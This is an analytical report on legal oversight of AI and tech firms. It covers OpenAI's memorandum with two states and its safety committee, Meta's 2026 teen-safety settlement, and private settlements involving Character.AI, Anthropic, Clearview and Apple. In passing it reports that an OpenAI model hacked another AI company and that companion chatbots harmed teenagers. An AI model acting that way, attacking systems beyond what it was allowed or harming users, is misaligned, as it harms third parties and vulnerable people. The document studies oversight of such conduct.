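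OpenAI slowed its training after the incident and promised new safeguards. It had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. By early September OpenAI had classed its next model, Astra, as having critical capabilities for cyberattacks, a level for which the framework did not yet specify any safeguards. OpenAI then released Astra, and the committee must have allowed it, because it has the final say on releases. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 9 September, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article.

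Staffing may be the committee's biggest practical problem. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the foundation oversees the company full time. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's suit that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

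If the committee lacks engineers, the foundation could probably get them under paragraph 13, which requires the company to give it whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The most likely explanation for a lack of engineers is therefore that the foundation has not insisted on having them. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay for the engineers.

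In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These assessors may well learn more than part-time directors can. But the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to have them, so it could presumably end the programme without telling either state.

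### The rest of the first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant on five and "potentially noncompliant" on three. On another eight it could only presume compliance, mostly because OpenAI had published too little to check. Its ratings of the main commitments were:

| Commitment and paragraph | Rating | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
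| The foundation appoints the company's directors (2) | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety (8) | Potentially noncompliant | Hugging Face and other incidents |
| The committee has an approval right (9) | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| The committee can halt a release (11) | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
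| The company supplies staff and resources (13) | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff for oversight |
| A second director serves only the foundation (14) | To be determined | The deadline was in October |
| Most of the company's directors are independent (15) | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties to OpenAI |
| The company reports to the public every year (17) | To be determined | No report had appeared |
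| The foundation gives notice of major changes (19) | Presumed compliant | No known change required notice |

OpenAI met paragraph 14 on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano to the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded an AI safety research centre. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think that OpenAI, or the industry, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

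The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That may be right, but he has the expertise to question OpenAI's engineers and has no seat on the company's board. The harder problem is that most of the foundation's directors have divided loyalties. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, so when the foundation considers whether to overrule the company, most of the people voting are overseeing their own decisions. Two of the nine, who joined in July 2026, also run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

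The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", which seems fair. Its criticism on safety is less careful. It accuses OpenAI of dismantling safety teams since the restructuring, but it also reports that OpenAI dissolved the four teams over about two years, so at least some were gone before the memorandum existed.

Directors' private investments are another concern. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general to investigate, Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict of interest policies but doesn't forbid such deals. The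 company's board also decides which directors count as independent.

OpenAI appears not to have published an annual report by early December 2026. Paragraph 17 sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year, but the natural reading is that the first report was due in late October. The delay is hard to excuse because this is one of the easiest commitments to keep. Anthropic, a rival that is also a public benefit corporation, has published a report even though it has no similar agreement with the states. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings and ends with comments from the trust that helps oversee it. Such a report gives outsiders specific statements to check, though it is not independent evidence.

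The states did not require the foundation to spend a set amount on charity. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at almost $200 billion, so this is about 0.5% of it. An ordinary private foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but most of the OpenAI foundation's wealth is in shares it cannot yet sell on a stock market.

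### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential papers with the SEC for a stock market listing but had not decided when to go ahead. It said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

Selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself end the foundation's control, because the foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N stock. The sale might not require notice under paragraph 19 either, but it could make directors easier to remove. Suppose every ordinary share carries one vote and the foundation uses its 26% to defend a director. Other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach the two-thirds required for removal. If the foundation's stake fell to 10%, they would need only 74%. The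 foundation could appoint a similar director as a replacement, but repeated removals would put heavy pressure on its board.

A listing would also make the financial cost of safety decisions more visible. If the committee delayed an important model, the share price might fall the same day, reducing the value of the foundation's own stake. The warrant makes this worse because it pays out only if the price rises tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed. Paragraph 8 forbids the company's directors to put shareholders' financial interests first in safety decisions, but investors can still complain and employees can still watch the value of their shares.

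*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission, despite their different legal structures. The committee's two delays are slight evidence against that conclusion, though OpenAI has not disclosed what they cost. A stock market listing would be a much harder test of whether OpenAI puts its mission first.

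A stock market listing could also bring some benefits. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to make OpenAI explain its governance risks to investors before it lists. A proper explanation would have to cover the committee's powers, so the public might learn what "safety and security" means in the unpublished contract. More shareholders could also sue over the board's duty to weigh the company's public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation do this only if together they own at least 2% of the shares, which in OpenAI's case would cost around $15 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Most investors who sued would probably want higher profits, but a pension fund or charity that cared about safety could afford to sue too.

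### How durable and how legitimate?

The structure required by the memorandum is still in place, but it is unproven in practice. The foundation still controls the board, the committee still exists, and OpenAI appointed the second independent director on time. However, the annual report seems to be late, and no court has yet enforced any part of the memorandum. As with the tobacco agreement, the specific promises have mostly held up better than the broad ones. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI met a deadline for appointing a director, but it is almost impossible for them to check whether a duty to think only of the mission is being followed. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in November 2026, so it is at least willing to go to court. The memorandum has not yet been tested by a stock market listing or by an attorney general who did not negotiate it.

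The deal's legitimacy rests more on the attorneys general's authority than on the procedure they followed. Both are elected and had clear power over the charity. Civic groups also had real influence before the deal. The Economic Security Project describes EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 groups, as a driving force behind California's investigation. But the public had no formal chance to comment on the final terms, which an FTC order would have provided, and no judge reviewed them. Publishing the documents that define the committee's powers would take OpenAI little effort and would let the people the committee is supposed to benefit see what the two states obtained for them.

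## What does Meta's 2026 settlement with the states show?

Ten months after California and Delaware made their agreements with OpenAI, both states joined a much larger settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Unlike those agreements, the Meta settlement has a judge's approval. The case was about social media, but it is the most recent large attempt to set product rules for a technology industry through a consent judgment, and some of the officials behind it are already turning to AI companies. In the week of the settlement, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, also opened an investigation into how an OpenAI model came to hack another AI company, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026).

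### The case and who settled

The states filed their federal complaint in October 2023. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) sorts the allegations into three groups: that Meta deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, that it used features that "induce compulsive use" by minors, and that it collected data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, in breach of COPPA. Meta denied the allegations. In an earlier ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed part of the case but let much of the consumer protection claim go ahead.

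Four of the states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August 2026. It was a bellwether, a first trial that helps both sides judge what the remaining cases are worth. The four states wanted changes to the platforms and roughly $200 billion in penalties. Daily Journal reports that jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert. According to PBS News, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying the day before the settlement.

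The settlement came on 26 August. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) describes more than two years of prior talks involving lawyers and technical experts for all parties. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Accounts differ on how many attorneys general took part. The joint motion names 29 states as plaintiffs in the federal case, and some others had sued in their own courts. The settlement resolves the claims of 51 jurisdictions (47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories), according to *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (Georgia Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta's figure of 52 probably includes Texas, which signed a separate agreement. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

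### What Meta has to change

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the conduct terms, most of which last ten years. They apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

- Teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and need a parent's permission to turn the limit off.
- By default, both apps block them between midnight and 6 a.m.
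- Meta mutes notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, except for direct messages and safety alerts.
- Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems do not personalise, and parents can insist on it.
- Meta hides the number of likes by default and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup.

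Some of the terms only require Meta to keep doing what it already did, such as making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. These terms still have value because Meta could previously have dropped those protections at any time. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) also distinguishes company policy from a legally binding restriction.

All of these rules depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, because a 14-year-old it mistakes for an adult gets none of the protections. Within a year, Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart and meet certain accuracy thresholds, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

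Texas had not joined the multistate suit. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it made its own deal with Meta on the same day for more than $1 billion. The product terms are similar, with the same two-hour limit and stricter age checks. FOX 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion, overhaul teen features* reports that the terms also last ten years, and that Texas had accused Meta of failing to protect children from online predators.

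The settlement seems to do little about AI. The joint motion is about Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's list of terms does not mention chatbots or AI characters. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that he had hoped a national deal would be as strong as what his state had already won, including a ban on romantic or sexual conversations between AI chatbots and minors. The daily limit and the night block exempt direct messages so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. If Meta treats a conversation with a chatbot as a direct message, a teenager could keep talking to it during the night block.

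The age of the case probably explains the omission. The states drafted their complaint in 2023, when the main worry was the feed, and a consent decree has to stay within the general scope of the complaint. By the time they settled, some teenagers had moved on to a kind of product the complaint didn't cover. E-cigarettes made the tobacco agreement outdated in a similar way, but only several years after it was signed.

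### Who checks that Meta complies

Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor can interview staff, examine systems, read raw data and internal documents, and take any concern directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

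The states can also ask the court to hold Meta in contempt if it breaks the terms, because they are part of a consent judgment. California could not do this if OpenAI broke its memorandum. The auditor's task is better than PwC's was under Facebook's first FTC order, because it checks Meta against terms the states negotiated rather than against the company's own programme.

The public will learn less. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the outside check but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Confidentiality hardly matters for some terms, since any parent can see whether Instagram stops working at midnight. But outsiders cannot measure how many teenagers Meta has misclassified as adults, which is probably where compliance is most likely to fail.

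### The money that depends on Google and TikTok

*Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the multistate settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years, with $12.1 billion guaranteed. Meta gives a total of about $18 billion, which appears to include Texas. It says it will certainly pay $12.7 billion of that, and will pay the other $5.3 billion only if its main rivals accept similar terms.

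Those rivals are TikTok and YouTube, which Google owns. To release the whole $5.3 billion, both must adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each must also pay $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's extra payment depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. (Bansal and Hendrix name Snap as a third competitor covered by the clause, but Meta and Calvert mention only two.) On Meta's figures, the main outcomes would be:

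| What the rivals do | Meta pays | Rivals pay | States receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither joins | $12.7 billion | Nothing | $12.7 billion |
| Both adopt the measures, but only one pays | $15.35 billion | $5.3 billion | $20.65 billion |
| Both adopt the measures and pay | $18 billion | $10.6 billion | $28.6 billion |

The states therefore stand to gain another $15.9 billion if both rivals join, two-thirds of it from the rivals. That gives the states a strong reason to threaten Google and TikTok with lawsuits, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, promised after the settlement that they "will not stand down". But the clause is weaker than the tobacco agreement's escrow laws, because it does not require companies outside the settlement to do anything.

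Meta's position is more mixed. If both rivals join, it pays $5.3 billion more and must tighten its own daily limit and lengthen the night block, but it no longer loses teenagers to less restricted apps. If the rivals stay out, a girl who spends three hours a day on Instagram may well spend the third on TikTok once the two-hour limit stops her, and TikTok can then sell the advertising for that hour.

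Meta does not seem to have counted on them to join. It expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly what $12.7 billion in ten equal yearly payments is worth today at 5% interest. If Meta had thought it would probably have to pay the further $5.3 billion, the expense should have been larger.

Calvert thinks that Google and TikTok may prefer to pay now instead of being sued later. But if Google believed that losing a lawsuit would cost it $20 billion, paying $5.3 billion to avoid one would make financial sense only if it put its chance of losing at about 27% or more. This ignores legal fees, which would favour settling, and the advertising income Google would lose from the new limits, which would favour fighting. Each company also has a reason to let the other settle first. If YouTube blocked teenagers at midnight and TikTok did not, TikTok would gain users from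 both YouTube and Meta.

TikTok was already under pressure because Alabama planned to take it to trial in September, before any other state. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reported that neither company responded to requests for comment when Meta settled. In early November, AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a longer study by Calvert, still said that Meta would "potentially" pay the $18 billion, which suggests the rivals had not met the conditions by then.

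### Is the price too low?

Eastman (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*, reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt". The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, calculates that Meta earns enough profit in about ten days to cover a year's share of the $17 billion. If the rivals stay out, about seven days of profit would cover it.

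The settlement can be compared with New Mexico's case, which went to trial. In March 2026 a jury there found that Meta had endangered young users and set a penalty of $375 million, at $5,000 per violation (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). That is nearly $180 for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents. Meta's guaranteed payment to the other 47 states is a little over $40 per resident, spread over ten years. The comparison is rough, since the claims were not identical and Meta said it would appeal, but it suggests that the 47 states gave up a chance of much more money.

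The states reply that they got the largest state consumer protection settlement since the tobacco settlement, and that money was not the main point. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office stressed "meaningful, long-term changes" to Meta's products and called the deal "only the first step". This defence is reasonable, because a jury can award penalties but cannot design a night mode, and an appeal could have delayed any changes for years.

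Other critics doubt that the changes are the right ones. Jennifer King of Stanford University notes that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts so that a user never reaches the end. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thinks the settlement relies too much on parents to police their children. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) says more will be needed to deal with how Meta uses young people's data. On this point the agreement resembles Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which also left the advertising business in place.

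### Age checks, free speech and Meta's rivals

Age checks affect adults as well as teenagers. To find teenagers who claim to be adults, Meta has to estimate everyone's age, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it checked 150 million adults and misjudged 1% of them, 1.5 million people might have to show an identity document or a video of their face to get their normal account back. Calvert reports an objection that these checks threaten privacy and anonymity. Meta responds that app stores should verify ages and pass the information to developers. Users would then not have to prove their age to every app, but the cost and legal risk would move from Meta to Apple and Google.

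Calvert reports a second objection, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. A law that stopped 16-year-olds from reading lawful posts after midnight would certainly face a challenge. Meta's consent avoids the problem, as the tobacco companies' consent did for billboards. Meta gave up its own objection as part of a bargain. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, overstates this concession when she argues that by asking the court to approve these terms, Meta has admitted that the law can regulate platform design. Google or TikTok could still raise the same objection in court, and if either won, the states would have rules for Meta that they could not extend to its competitors.

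Critics also accuse Meta of using the settlement against those competitors. Calvert cites the phrase "regulatory capture via litigation", and Texas Policy Research's *Meta Settlement Raises Texas Parental Rights Questions* discusses whether the terms could become a barrier to competition. Meta can afford to build an accurate system for estimating ages, while a small app might struggle if states came to expect one from every app. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, says the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". He may be right that teenagers switch apps when one restricts them, but for the same reason Meta would profit from restrictions on the others. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann thinks Meta might move the whole industry to strict age checks, but doubts the settlement will stop the flood of lawsuits against the company.

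### How durable and how legitimate?

After three months, it is too early to know whether Meta will obey the judgment. The first serious test comes in August 2027, when its age checks must meet the accuracy thresholds. The design is promising in some ways, because the main limits are precise, an auditor has access to internal data, and a federal judge can punish a breach. The ten-year term is half that of a normal FTC order but long compared with the life of a social media feature. AI companies could face similar terms, since a two-hour limit would be easy to apply to a companion chatbot, but it would be much harder to find such a simple number for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

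More can be said now about the settlement's legitimacy. Its terms are public, and voters elect most of the attorneys general who negotiated them. Individuals and school districts did not sign it and can still pursue their thousands of suits. Unlike the OpenAI memorandum, the settlement followed a week of testimony in open court.

The settlement did much worse at giving those affected a hearing. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the judgment on 26 August, the day the parties filed it, whereas the public had 60 days to comment on the Microsoft decree. She knew the case well, but she had to decide only whether the deal was "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, and courts presume that a deal is valid if the parties bargained at arm's length. Some young people welcomed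 the result, and Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said they had demanded such protections for years. But teenagers who object to the limits, and adults who will have to prove their age, had no chance to address the judge before the terms took effect.

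## What do private plaintiffs obtain when AI companies settle?

Private plaintiffs who settle with AI companies usually get money, and outsiders often cannot find out whether they got anything else. These plaintiffs can usually keep their settlement terms secret, whereas Meta's promises to the states are public because a court entered them as its judgment. The comparison below covers four settlements from very different kinds of case.

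| Settlement | What the company must do differently | For how long | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Families in five cases with Character.AI and Google, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Only that the parties settled |
| Authors and publishers with Anthropic, final approval in July 2026 | Destroy its pirated copies of their books | A single act | The terms and the payments, but not the destruction |
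| The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others with Clearview AI, May 2022 | Keep its face database from most private customers and from Illinois agencies | Permanently for private customers, five years for Illinois agencies | The terms, but not who has access |
| Elon Musk's companies with Apple, September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Only that the claims are over |

### The families who sued Character.AI and Google

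Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters and companions. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that it did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, who had previously worked at Google and later returned, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

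On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the Florida court that they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle", Dawn reported. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

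Dawn reported that the settlements still needed court approval. Judges often have to approve a settlement made on behalf of a child, to make sure the adults have not given up the claim for too little. But the judge can complete that review, which protects the child in the case, without considering whether the product is now safe for other children.

Character.AI made its most important safety change before it settled. In autumn 2025 it said it would stop letting users under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, since the company acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. But legislators and regulators were raising the same questions. A journalist can test whether the ban works by trying to open an account as a 15-year-old, but nobody outside the settlement knows whether Character.AI promised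 the families it would keep the ban.

Nearly a week after the settlement became public, Character.AI and the families' law firm said in a joint statement that the company would "push others across the industry to adopt similar safety standards". That promise is too vague for anyone to enforce. The statement also said the families would continue their education and advocacy, so the settlement does not seem to have silenced them altogether.

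The settlement also ended a promising test of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway had let most of Garcia's case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected. An appeals court might eventually have decided the question for every chatbot company in its region, but now later plaintiffs will have to argue it again.

### Musk's companies and Apple

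In 2025, Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that Apple's integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone broke antitrust law. This case is separate from his suit over OpenAI's structure. On 14 September 2026, the companies, X Corp. and SpaceXAI, asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple permanently. Judge Mark Pittman granted the request the same day (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The filing did not give the terms, and the claims against OpenAI continued.

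OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the terms of SpaceXAI's deal with Apple, arguing that they might undermine the claims it still faced (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). For example, if Apple had agreed to offer SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok, on the iPhone alongside ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that its rival was no longer shut out, so any continuing harm was smaller than the suit alleged.

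Pittman ordered the parties to give him a copy of the settlement to read in private, as Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports. He then ruled that OpenAI could not see it because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). This ruling weakly suggests that the deal did not much change how Apple offers chatbots, since a term about Grok would have been hard to call irrelevant. Apple may also have paid money, or Musk's companies may have given up a weak claim.

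The judge read the agreement only to decide what OpenAI could see, and he did not have to consider whether it was good for iPhone users or other AI companies. A consent decree with the Justice Department over the same claims would have gone through Tunney Act review, but a private antitrust settlement can affect the same market without public scrutiny.

### Why private settlements are usually secret

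An individual plaintiff who asks for a safety rule bears the cost, while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot made by Larkspur, the invented developer, has harmed a boy. Larkspur offers his family $5 million in a confidential settlement, or $3 million with a public promise to keep children off the product. If the family's lawyer takes a third, the promise costs the family about $1.3 million and the lawyer about $0.7 million. Some bereaved parents would still choose the promise, but a family with medical bills may not be able to afford it. The lawyer must follow the client's wishes, but has a financial reason to prefer the confidential settlement.

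Larkspur would pay extra for secrecy because other families may sue. If they knew it had paid $5 million, they would start their own negotiations at that sum. A safety promise made public would also give later plaintiffs a standard to use against the company. These concerns are greatest for a company that faces many claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five new private complaints against OpenAI in the same week as suits from eight states.

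Defendants also pay to avoid a public trial, so many settle just before one begins. In January 2026 a young woman known as K.G.M. was about to take four social media companies to trial in Los Angeles, claiming they had designed their platforms to addict young users. Snap settled confidentially a week before jury selection, and TikTok reached an agreement in principle hours before it began, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Her claims against Meta and YouTube went ahead.

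Florida, where Garcia sued, limits secrecy in settlements. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act voids any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. A newspaper or another affected person can challenge such an agreement. The Act might stop Character.AI from using a settlement to hide evidence that its chatbots are dangerous, if a court accepted that a chatbot can be a public hazard. The public still might not learn what the company paid or promised, because those terms may contain no information about the danger.

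### The authors' class action against Anthropic

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many others. If the case settles, those who haven't opted out lose their own claims. Most of them never meet the lawyers or see the negotiations, so Federal Rule 23(e) requires notice to the class, a hearing, and a judge's finding that the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". A company that settles with a whole class therefore has to accept that the terms will be public.

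Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024. The company had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that using books to train its models was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. He then let the authors represent a class. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, which would have come to more than $72 billion for the 482,460 works the settlement covered.

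The parties agreed on $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. That is only about 2% of the maximum that courts can award, but four times the $750 they award most often, as federal judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín noted when approving the deal on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026)). Several authors objected that the sum was too low, but the judge thought they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial, including the risk that an appeals court would find a multibillion-dollar award excessive.

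Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of the class members' books. This has little effect on its products, because Anthropic says it did not use the pirated files to train any model it has released commercially. The remedy is much narrower than the model deletion that the Federal Trade Commission required of Everalbum and WW.

Some class members also asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models, a licensing scheme, credit to authors in Claude's answers, and an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín rejected these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. A judge who reviews a class settlement can approve or refuse it, but cannot add terms that the parties did not negotiate. She also had to evaluate the settlement by the interests of the rightsholders, most of whom seem to have been satisfied. By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works,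 and only 350 had validly opted out.

The authors who settled with Anthropic gave up only their claims about how it had acquired and copied the listed books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later conduct and over what its models produce, and the owners of books not on the list gave up no claims. The settlement therefore protects Anthropic from fewer lawsuits than the $1.5 billion it paid might suggest. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have already filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

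The settlement's price may influence other developers more than its conduct terms. A company that can buy a book for $20 and scan it has good reason to do so if it might have to pay $3,000 for a pirated copy. Alsup's fair use ruling, which underlies that calculation, still stands but does not bind courts in other cases, as Silicon Canals points out. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* also notes that the deal closed the case without creating a precedent for the industry.

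Judicial review helped the class most by reducing the lawyers' fees. The class lawyers first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million, nearly seven times the value of their time at normal rates. Martínez-Olguín called this a windfall and awarded about $101.6 million. The reduction is worth about $195 for each claimed work. Using the final figures, the author Courtney Milan calculated a payment of about $3,127 per work, which authors often have to split equally with their publishers. Nobody would have reviewed the fees this way in a confidential settlement between two companies.

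Payment has taken longer. Two groups of lawyers appealed over their exclusion from the fees, and a class member appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of books without a registered copyright. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website in November, the administrator expected to send the first payments, covering about 70% of each award, in the week of November 23. The rest depends on Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million, originally due in September 2027. Anthropic's stock market listing has made it due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The court has kept jurisdiction, so the authors could return to it if Anthropic failed to pay.

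### The limits on Clearview's face database

Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs it collected from the internet. In May 2020 the ACLU and several Illinois groups sued it under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces. They asked for an injunction instead of damages, so Clearview could not settle simply by paying them. In the settlement, it accepted limits on its business and paid $250,000 towards their legal costs.

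Clearview agreed to a permanent injunction, covering the whole country, that keeps most private companies and individuals out of the database (ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*). The exceptions follow the Illinois law, which does not apply to many banks, for example. For five years Clearview also had to:

- refuse access to state and local agencies in Illinois, including the police;
- refuse access to every private entity in Illinois, even one that the law exempts;
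- try to screen out photographs taken or uploaded in Illinois.

A judge signed the consent order on 11 May 2022, so these five-year limits end in May 2027. After that, Illinois police can use Clearview again unless the law changes. The agreement also requires Clearview to maintain a form that lets Illinois residents block searches for their faces, and sets no end date for this requirement.

Clearview agreed to a nationwide ban that an Illinois judge might well have been unable to impose after a trial under a state statute.

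The permanent ban restricted Clearview less than it might seem, because the company had already stopped giving private customers access. The agreement refers to a time before it "ceased providing or selling access" to them. As with some of Meta's terms, the order turned an existing policy into a legal duty. Clearview could still sell to federal agencies, and to state and local governments outside Illinois. Its chief executive had said earlier in 2022 that it would focus on federal agencies, according to The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access*. Samuel Adams, a privacy researcher, was right only about government sales when he said that the deal did not restrict sales in the other 49 states (ASIS's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*).

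Despite its heading, the term "Deletion of Facial Vectors" gave the plaintiffs almost nothing. Clearview promised to delete the face scans it had made while it was still serving private customers. But the agreement lets it make the scans again while working under the law's exemption for government contractors, and acknowledges that it may already have done so.

The permanent ban could also end early, because it lapses if Illinois, Congress or another legislature changes the law in a way that would let Clearview sell to private customers. Clearview can then ask the court to confirm that the ban has ended, and the plaintiffs can object. Clearview would have an easier case than a company relying on *Rufo*, because the terms of the agreement largely settle the matter in its favour.

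Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Clearview has obeyed the agreement, because it provides for no monitor or public reports. Only the parties may enforce it, so a person who discovered that a shop was using the database to identify customers could alert the ACLU but could not take Clearview back to court under the order. Without a leak or a whistleblower, a breach could easily go unnoticed. BuzzFeed News revealed many of Clearview's private customers in 2020 only because it obtained a leaked list.

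The ACLU obtained more control over Clearview's conduct than a later class action did. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave class members a 23% stake in Clearview, which could not afford a large cash payment. More than 20 attorneys general had objected, partly because the deal did not restrict what the company could do. The deal also gave people who had sued over the use of their faces a financial interest in Clearview's growth.

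### Who asks for more than money

The Clearview settlement is good evidence that a private suit can produce a public rule, but it depended on an unusual plaintiff. The ACLU did not need compensation and wanted a result it could publish. It could also offer Clearview something valuable, a promise not to sue over the same practices in future as long as the company complied. The writers who sued in *Bartz* made nearly the opposite trade, taking money and keeping their future claims.

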